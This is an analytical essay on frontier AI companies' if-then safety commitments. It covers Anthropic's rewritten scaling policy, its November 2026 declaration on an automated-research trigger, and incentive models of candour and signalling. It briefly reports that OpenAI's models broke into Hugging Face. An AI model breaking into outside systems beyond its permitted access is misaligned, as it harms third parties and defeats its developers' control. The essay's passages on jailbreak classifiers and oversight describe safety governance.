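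The redactions also changed what an outsider would conclude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at the model Mythos. The data points for internal models rule this out. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying openly that progress was accelerating, and he thinks outsiders should have believed them.

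Secrecy was only part of the problem. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were all quite uncertain about how to put it together. Publishing everything would have let more people join the argument but might not have settled it.

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a filing that warns investors of risks. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended version on 2 November, it added that it had failed to notice one in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the trigger. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude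 Mythos 5.2 (the document describing a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that this model had not met the trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to announce that the company had met the trigger. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

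The system card and the filing can both be true, though they appear to conflict. In February the trigger depended on what "a model could" do. Since April, one way to meet it has depended on the pace of progress, which is the result of a series of models and the people developing them. Anthropic might therefore expect its progress to double even if it has no model that could replace its researchers and no single model that accounts for the doubling. Developers usually report whether a model meets a trigger in its system card, but someone who read only the system card would have been wrong a day later about whether the trigger had been met.

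An ordinary if-then commitment leaves out its author's forecast. But Anthropic's trigger can be met by what the company expects, so declaring it met amounts to forecasting that progress will be at least twice as fast, plausibly because of AI, and is likely to accelerate further. This forecast is vague. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or give a date or an expected rate, and METR could not disclose forecasts for future models.

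### What the determination required

Meeting the trigger obliged Anthropic to carry on with plans it had already made. According to Williams and Freund, the company committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of its safety projects. The plans include the logging, security research and search for jailbreaks described in earlier sections, as well as systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour using tools that examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before the determination. It calls the Roadmap's contents public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

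The policy's more demanding consequences apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes cross the automated-research trigger. When a Risk Report covers such a model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted version. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. Appendix A's promises to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful also apply only to highly capable models.

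It isn't obvious that Anthropic had an obligation to act yet. It declared the trigger met because of models it expected to develop, having just stated that its newest released model did not meet the trigger. On a strict reading, the trigger could be met before any highly capable model existed, in which case neither the external review nor the delay would be required yet. On a looser reading, Appendix A already applied, since one of its promises covers a company that "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which reading it used, but wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

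The determination is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the danger, because it led mostly to work already in progress. A company with only mild concerns could have made it too. If it had led to a halt, it would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to justify one. But a company has less reason to avoid declaring the trigger met when doing so requires little extra work.

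### A trigger that anyone could check

Central banks have more experience with public conditions of this kind. In August 2013, the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate above 0.5 percent at least until unemployment in the United Kingdom had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank's forecast implied it would take about three years to reach the threshold. Britain's statistics office publishes the unemployment rate every month, so anyone could check whether the condition had been met without relying on the Bank's data or opinion.

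Unemployment fell below 7 percent in the three months to February 2014, about two years ahead of the forecast. By then the Bank had replaced the threshold with guidance that referred to spare capacity in the economy, meaning how much more people and businesses could produce before pushing up inflation. The Bank did not raise its interest rate until November 2017.

The Bank had not broken a promise, since it had described 7 percent as the point at which it would reconsider. It had also listed circumstances, such as a forecast of high inflation, in which the guidance would lapse earlier. But its real concern was inflation, and it had used unemployment to judge how soon inflation would become a danger. The 7 percent figure turned out to be a poor guide to that. Many more people found jobs than the Bank had expected, while productivity and pay stayed weak, so unemployment of 7 percent didn't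 mean that the economy was running out of room to grow.

Readers learned a good deal from this failure. They could compare the Bank's forecast with the official figures and see that it had been wrong by years. When the Bank left its interest rate alone, they could see that it no longer believed 7 percent meant what it had thought in August. The public couldn't follow Anthropic's change of mind in November 2026 in this way, because it had neither the measurements nor the forecast. But the Bank's new guidance was much more like Anthropic's trigger, because it relied on spare capacity, which is closer than unemployment to what matters for inflation but can't be observed. Economists have to estimate it, and they disagree.

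Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Its first policy required a full set of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one set three days late, and that it had replaced some placeholder autonomy tests specified in the policy. It could find these lapses, and outsiders could understand them, because the rules were precise. But Anthropic judged that the lapses had made almost no difference to safety, and that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the predefined tests because they might miss new risks, or might trigger safeguards long before a model was dangerous. A failure to make "an affirmative case" would be much harder to catch, since people can disagree about how good a case has to be.

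People who write if-then commitments have to choose between a trigger that outsiders can check and one that describes the danger itself. If the trigger is an official statistic, a test score or an amount of computing power, everyone can see when it has been met. But the writers may later find that it no longer marks the danger and have good reason to replace it, and outsiders will struggle to tell that honest revision from an excuse. If the trigger describes the danger itself, such as the start of rapid self-improvement in AI, the writers have less reason to replace it, and its wording shows more clearly what they fear, but outsiders have to rely on them to say when it has been met.

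An author can use both kinds. Anthropic's policy suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure triggers for automated research, with less demanding safeguards attached, though Anthropic has not yet done so. Suppose it had promised in February to publish its measurements if its models' scores on a public index of capabilities rose 50% faster than in the previous year. Analysts would still have argued about the exact rate, as they did over METR's, but the condition would probably have been met well before November. Anthropic would then have had to explain why it thought the more serious trigger had not been met, which would have meant stating what it believed was causing the acceleration and where the trend was heading.

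## Does a costly consequence make a company less candid about the trigger?

When the evidence about a trigger is unclear, someone at the company has to judge whether the trigger has been met. If the company would lose months of work by saying yes, that may influence the judgement. A strict "then" could therefore make a company's reports about the "if" less reliable. This would make it harder to infer beliefs from if-then commitments, because the strictest commitments look the most sincere.

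### When declaring is expensive

Let b be the probability, in the company's own view, that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this publicly is worth more to the company the higher b is, because a dangerous model needs the safeguards that follow a declaration. Suppose it is also worth a little whatever b is, because outsiders give the company credit for caution. Let D be the cost of declaring, which includes everything the commitment then requires. With some made-up numbers, the company declares when

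100b + 5 > D

If D is 10, the company declares as soon as b is above 0.05. If D is 65, it waits until b is above 0.6. A larger D therefore makes a declaration stronger evidence and silence weaker evidence.

A reader with no idea what the company thinks would treat every value of b between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so their average estimate would start at 0.5. When D is 10, a declaration raises that estimate only to 0.525, while silence lowers it to 0.025. When D is 65, a declaration raises it to 0.8, but silence lowers it only to 0.3. Silence is therefore reassuring when the consequence would hurt the company little, but a silent company facing one that would hurt it a lot may still think there is an even chance that its model is dangerous.

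A costly consequence also makes a company slower to report that it has crossed the threshold. Suppose a company builds five models in a row and becomes more confident with each one that it has crossed the threshold.

| Model | b | If declaring costs 10 | If declaring costs 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | Silent | Silent |
| Second | 0.10 | Declares | Silent |
| Third | 0.30 | Declares | Silent |
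| Fourth | 0.50 | Declares | Silent |
| Fifth | 0.70 | Declares | Declares |

Nobody in this example lies, but companies usually have to publish something about each model, and "this model has not crossed the threshold" sounds equally reassuring whether b is 0.01 or 0.59. A company facing a D of 65 would also have reason not to follow the cautious rule that Anthropic adopted in 2024, which was to apply safeguards once it could no longer show that a model was far from a trigger. That rule requires declaring at a low b, long before the company would think it worthwhile.

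Readers need a rough idea of D to interpret either a declaration or silence. If D is below 5, the company declares even when b is zero, and if D is above 105, it never declares. In both cases, readers learn nothing about b. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined until 2026, so outsiders could only guess what a declaration would have cost it.

So far the company has known its own b and only had to decide whether to announce it, but pressure could also affect b itself. Suppose the people who assess a model know what a high number would mean for their colleagues and, without quite intending to, arrive at two-thirds of the figure they would otherwise have reached. With D at 65, the company now stays silent until an unpressured assessment would have been above 0.9. A reader who knew D could correct for the first distortion, but to correct for this one they would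 need to know how far the assessors' judgement had shifted, which the assessors may not know themselves.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

There is some testimony that this kind of pressure exists. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy and led the February 2026 rewrite. He described the experience in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay he published on the day of the rewrite.

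Karnofsky's account concerns two of the higher triggers in the old policy, one for models that could help state programmes develop weapons and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. People generally understood the policy to mean that once a model reached either trigger, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach these triggers within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff knew that declaring that a model had reached either trigger could greatly damage the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt heavy pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities,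 and also that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

This is one participant's account, and Karnofsky doesn't describe a particular decision that the pressure nearly changed. He had also spent about a year arguing for a new policy that his account helps to justify. On the other hand, such an account is awkward to publish about one's employer. Another employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of the rewritten policy. Thomas's remark supports Karnofsky's general point but adds no example.

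The commenter aysja objected that if fear of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent risk, this casts serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit being wrong, not pressure from executives. His reply is more reassuring about the executives than about the assessments. An auditor might find the original figure in a document if an executive had overruled it, but assessors who lean towards a convenient answer may never produce a more accurate figure.

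A better response to a high D than keeping quiet is to build the safeguards early, so that declaring is less of a burden when the time comes. Karnofsky thinks this happened with Anthropic's first biological trigger. Researchers prioritised classifiers that block dangerous material largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, and many departments then had to cooperate to make the classifiers work in products. He doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same resistance without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. With the higher triggers, staff saw no safeguards they could finish in time. They could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that they would not have to meet the requirements soon. He concluded that a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, a strict "then"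 is most likely to distort judgements about the "if" when a company has no honest way to make the "then" manageable.

A company can also reduce D by narrowing what the commitment requires. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated the standard. Karnofsky recalls that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technical employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time it had. The change may have been right, but someone who had read the older policy and then heard about the activation would have overestimated the burden Anthropic had accepted by being cautious.

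OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts against the simplest version of the argument. The halt attached to its Critical trigger for cyberattacks is about as severe as any consequence a company has published, yet OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the trigger. After the Hugging Face break-in, though, a confident denial would have been hard to defend. OpenAI was also able to specify the missing safeguards within weeks, and a company that expects a halt to last weeks faces a much smaller D than one that expects it to last years.

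### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", according to an employee's summary quoted by Mowshowitz. The pause would apply whenever the company's ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level its models had reached. A later version, quoted by Williams and Freund, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". A missing safeguard did not always require a full pause, since Anthropic promised in an earlier version that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to bring the risk down to acceptable levels in the meantime. But apart from the competitor clauses described earlier, the standard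 was the risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other companies were doing.

The rewrite removed this general promise. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them unconditionally. Stronger measures that it had presented as its own obligations became recommendations for the whole industry. The promise to delay now appears only in Appendix A, and applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic no longer promises an "affirmative case" that it has made risks acceptable once a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had found this trigger very hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it broke its remaining unconditional promises. The company replaced the threat to stop with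 Risk Reports and a published Roadmap of safety goals.

In the new policy, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful companies could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

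The accompanying announcement gave three further reasons, including the grey zone. Karnofsky, who shared responsibility for METR's early proposals, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He expects Anthropic to stay in the grey zone for a long time, and thinks people would accuse it of crying wolf if it stopped during that period.

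The other reasons were politics and the difficulty of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. It had always expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, but had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. It cited a RAND report, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered keeping its structure and defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. In the model's terms, Anthropic could have lowered D quietly by weakening the "then", but it chose to lower D openly.

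The announcement does not mention pressure on risk assessments. That reason comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and says the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Anthropic presented the political climate as one of the causes, but Karnofsky says he had not recently learned anything new about the prospects for regulation. Both accounts may be sincere, since the board had to approve the policy and its members may have had their own reasons. Even so, the company and the policy's main author differ on which belief changed in early 2026.

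Thomas's recollections suggest that no single belief changed suddenly. Staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, and drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months, though Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only "very recently". This makes it less likely that Anthropic rewrote the policy in a hurry because a particular model was about to cross a threshold. The prospect of crossing one may still have motivated the whole effort, and Karnofsky more or less says that it did. He wanted to finish the revision well before a model reached a trigger, because if Anthropic abandoned a promise at the last possible moment, other companies would conclude that they could scrap their own promises as soon as those became inconvenient.

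### Is a cheap admission worth anything?

Williams and Freund set out three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the total risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. Their objection to the second option extends the candour argument. A company has a reason to understate its models' abilities if it can avoid a consequence by showing that they are weak, and to exaggerate the danger from its rivals if it can avoid the consequence by showing that those rivals are just as dangerous.

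Even so, they think something valuable has been lost, because a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and it might have prompted governments to deal with the collective action problem. Governments will not respond the same way if Anthropic reports that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies carrying on. In the model, when declaring costs 65, a government can infer from a declaration that b is above 0.6. When declaring costs 10, the government can infer only that b is above 0.05, and can reasonably wait for more evidence. When it costs 3, the government learns nothing from a declaration.

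One critic of the rewrite, aysja, argued that Anthropic had dealt with the temptation to misstate the risk simply by removing the consequences of stating it, which left the company free to deploy very unsafe models. Aysja also expected the temptation to return, because safety and commercial success will conflict more as AI becomes more powerful. Another critic compared publishing safety guidelines that one doesn't follow to preaching veganism while eating meat. Chris Painter of METR also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A binary trigger at least forces a company to answer yes or no at some point, even if late.

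Karnofsky concedes that regulators might dismiss Anthropic's recommendations to the industry as empty talk. They might also conclude that companies cannot keep risks low by themselves and that the state must act, and he considers both conclusions mostly true. He argues that the lost signal depends on who receives it. In today's politics, he expects that a company that stopped by itself would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company calling for a general slowdown is more persuasive when it is winning, much as the stronger player in a game is better placed to offer a draw.

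Another reply is that the old signal may have been weaker than it looked. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would stop for a significant time because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. Suppose that abandoning the rule would have lost the company 30 in trust. A declaration would then have set it back by 30 rather than 65, because it could have declared and abandoned the rule at the same time. It would therefore have been willing to declare whenever b was above 0.25, while readers who took the promise at face value would have inferred that b was above 0.6. By the same reasoning, an actual pause would still be a strong signal today, and perhaps a clearer one because no rule would have forced it, but the rewrite made such a pause less likely.

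A company also has some reason not to make the new admissions lightly, since calling its own product dangerous may drive away customers and attract regulators. But keeping bad news secret is risky too. Anthropic shares the full versions of its Risk Reports with most of its staff, and one commenter, who described how the company handles such evidence, expected a dozen people to resign and go public if it hid the evidence to avoid regulation. This is only a prediction, but it is one reason even a company with a high D might speak up.

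The November 2026 determination was the first prominent case under the new arrangement. The trigger descended from one of the two Karnofsky had felt pressure about. Meeting it required little extra work under the new policy, and Anthropic declared it met, as the model predicts when D falls. But Anthropic had also rewritten the trigger so that expectations could meet it, and it made the announcement in a filing for investors, where a company that omits a known risk may face lawsuits. In the model, a penalty for silence works like a bigger reward for declaring. If the penalty raised that reward from 5 to 35, a company facing a D of 65 would declare at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Penalizing companies for hiding bad news can therefore produce earlier warnings without making the consequences of a trigger milder.

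### Which beliefs became plainer

Readers can infer from Anthropic's rewritten policy where the company was most and least confident. Anthropic wrote that it expected to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry for models that could help novices make known weapons and for models that might sabotage their developer, though it could not guarantee this. It made no such prediction about models that help with new kinds of weapon. For models that automate AI research, it said that it expected to lead the industry in reducing risk but could not by itself guarantee how safe such AI would be. The old policy did not show these differences because it promised acceptable risk in every case.

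Anthropic also stated more openly that one company's restraint would do little good. Kaplan went further and described a situation in which rivals go ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk". This empirical claim is disputable, and it is more plausible for a company that follows its rivals than for one that reaches a dangerous capability first. Mowshowitz argues that when the most safety-minded company endorses the logic of a race, others become less willing to bear costs for safety. Others dispute the belief about politics. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, although its chief executive has helped to shape it with essays that dismiss a pause. Karnofsky says he does not think a race is inevitable and that Anthropic may be able to make one less likely, depending on circumstances.

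Part of the change is in values, though readers could easily mistake it for a change in belief. According to aysja, Anthropic's first policy stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In the new policy, Anthropic says that what matters from society's point of view is the total risk from all developers. Someone could move from the first position to the second without changing their estimate of how dangerous AI is or how rivals will behave, if they stopped thinking that a company has a special duty not to cause a catastrophe itself. Anthropic has not entirely given up the older idea, since it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

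Other beliefs are now harder to check. The old policy at least appeared to specify how much risk would make Anthropic stop. The new one does not specify this for a close race with careless rivals, the situation that worries the company most. It also does not list the safeguards that future models will need. Anthropic instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and admits that one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's. If Anthropic announces in 2027 that it has such an argument, outsiders will have no earlier list of safeguards to compare it with.

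Karnofsky believes a unilateral pause by Anthropic could be right in some future circumstances, and he has written a private document describing them. He doesn't want to turn it into a commitment, because the right decision would depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence the company could show to others. But he says he may publish the document without promising to follow it.

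## Why might a company adopt a commitment without holding the beliefs it suggests?

Pressure can lead a company to misjudge whether a model has met a trigger, even one the company believed in when writing it. But some companies may never have believed in their triggers. A company can have good reasons to publish a commitment about a danger it thinks is imaginary.

### What a company gains by signing

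The most obvious reason is reputation. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, advises them to announce their good actions, partly to get credit and partly to prompt other companies to follow. This is sensible advice for a sincere company, but a company can get the same credit for announcing a commitment without holding the beliefs it suggests.

After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff had also used the original commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He thought they had used them to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the commitments had helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors. Mowshowitz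 reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because he had expected the commitments to make strict rules more likely by showing that they worked. He declined to discuss fundraising. The disagreement about regulation is hard to settle because a voluntary pledge can both give lawmakers a model for a law and make one seem less urgent.

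Companies can have mixed motives for supporting laws too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law the company had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also hold back its competitors. The request might also reassure regulators and investors after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in also gave OpenAI an honest reason to change its mind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and the public learned of it from OpenAI.

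### When does a signature mean something?

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. Suppose that college teaches nothing useful, but able people find it easier. Then a degree may be worth the trouble only for them, and employers can infer ability from it. Economists call this costly signalling, and it works only if the signal is harder to get for people who lack the quality that employers want.

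Suppose that publishing an if-then commitment brings a company a benefit of 5. The trigger has a 0.3 chance of occurring, and complying would then cost 100. An unconcerned company sees no value in the safeguards and would have only a 0.1 chance of complying if the trigger occurred, perhaps because its staff insisted. Its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which is less than the benefit, so it adopts the commitment. A concerned company would value the safeguards at 120 if the trigger occurred and would have a 0.9 chance of complying. It adopts the commitment too, so a reader can't tell from the adoption which company is concerned.

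Now suppose that abandoning the commitment costs 30 in lost trust and resignations. The unconcerned company expects to pay

0.3 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30) = 11.1

which is more than it gains, so it doesn't sign. The concerned company still does.

| Expected gain from signing | Unconcerned company | Concerned company |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning is free | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 + 5.4 = 10.4 |
| Abandoning costs 30 | 5 − 11.1 = −6.1 | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 |

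Any penalty above about 7.4 would be enough to keep the unconcerned company from signing. But if publishing brought a benefit of 12 instead of 5, that company would sign despite the penalty of 30. So the more that customers, recruits and governments reward companies for having commitments, the less a commitment shows about their beliefs.

A company may also sign because it thinks the trigger is a long way off. If the unconcerned company put the chance of the trigger at 0.1, its expected loss would be only 3.7 even with the penalty, and it would sign. A reader can conclude from the signature that the company either wants the safeguards or doubts that it will ever need them.

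Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious plans because they face less pressure to carry them out. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On 16 of the criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five they counted as leading developers. On risk governance, G42, an Emirati company, scored 38 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent. They also suggest that the leading developers could learn from the others.

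If a company can abandon a commitment without consequence, publishing it is close to what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that nobody can enforce. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey rough information, but only if the sender and the listener want fairly similar things.

Suppose companies' concern for safety ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each company wants the public to think it is 0.1 more concerned than it is. If the public believed exact figures, every company would add 0.1 to its own, so the public can't believe them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a company can convey at most whether its concern is above or below 0.3. A company at exactly 0.3 wants the public to think it is at 0.4. The public would guess 0.15 if the company sent the lower message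 and 0.65 if it sent the higher one. Both guesses are equally far from 0.4, so the company has no reason to prefer either message. If companies wanted to seem more concerned than they are by 0.25 or more, their messages would convey nothing.

If companies make commitments to look better than they are, we should expect those commitments to be vague, and published frameworks often are. The median framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The vagueness could also be innocent, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

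### Did companies keep their pledges?

By July 2024, sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year later than the first group.

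Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, which takes a lot of work that customers never see. But Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies disclosed, and a company with excellent security has reason to keep the details private, so some of the eleven may have been doing more than their scores suggest.

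The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early was informative in Spence's sense, because it marked out companies that would have behaved well anyway. The study can't show whether signing made any company behave better, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without signing.

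Few of the White House commitments had triggers. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 came closer to an if-then commitment, and its first requirement, that each company publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025, was easy to check. That month, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, announced the watchdog group's finding that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the pledge.

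Four more companies eventually joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight companies without one included all three Chinese signatories. Some of the eight had done more than others. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework. The Seoul pledge carried no fine, so a company could take credit at the summit without ever writing a framework.

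Companies can weaken a framework after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Most companies published some account of their changes, such as a changelog or an announcement. But for 70 percent of the weakened commitments, someone who read only that account would not know which commitment had changed and in which direction, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

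Language models did most of the classification behind these figures, and no human apart from Zhu checked it. The 75 percent figure also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, so it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes, since changelog writers may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. But abandoning a promise hurts a company's reputation only if somebody notices. If outsiders noticed just 30 percent of abandoned promises, the penalty of 30 in the example would average 9. The unconcerned company's expected penalty would then be about 5.4, barely more than the benefit of 5.

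xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that in February 2025 it had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the promise of outside testing had gone, and xAI wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. They also judged that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety is a poor guide to what their companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and its reviewers include several researchers who share its concerns. Their possible bias is a reason to be careful with the judgement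 about leaders' sincerity, but it matters less for the weakened pledges because anyone can compare the texts.

A company can also avoid a burden by reading its commitment narrowly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The framework links that rating to safeguards against misalignment, which the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

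OpenAI's reading has some support in its 2025 framework, since the danger described there came from a model with both abilities. But OpenAI published this clarification together with the model, when the narrower reading made the release easier, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI had always meant this.

### Commitments that changed what companies did

Some commitments have led companies to do expensive work. Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks, which he credits largely to the company's policy. Staff had to build classifiers, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners who sell access to Claude ran the same protections.

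Anthropic had also published a report explaining why its safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky says that colleagues who consider loosening something often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This is a small version of the penalty for abandoning a commitment, and it seems to work without action from outside the company. It did not catch everything, since the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

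The jailbreak work is evidence that these policies are more than talk, but it is weaker evidence of what people at the company believe. Karnofsky describes getting help from busy people with other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. If some of them worked on the classifiers because the policy required it, their work shows that the commitment influenced what people at the company did, but not that they shared the belief behind it.

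The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks it led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to put much more effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He approves of the hiring but is less sure that working on the limits was the best use of people's time.

In 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, another expensive step that followed a trigger. But the Hugging Face break-in had just given the company a separate reason to be careful, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pause was due to the framework.

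### Was Anthropic's original pledge binding?

A critic complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied by quoting the policy's commitment to pause. He said the conditions were very clear, and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says such conversations were routine. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model from state-backed hackers. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders have to rely on his memory, but Thomas largely supports his account. Thomas wrote that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more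 ironclad view of these commitments" than Anthropic now takes. He thought this showed poor judgement, and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

Anthropic's defenders point out that, under the policy's text, the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and could loosen its safeguards if other developers behaved dangerously. Thomas adds that no version of the policy explained what a "commitment" was or what would happen if the company broke one. Hubinger says he had claimed only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

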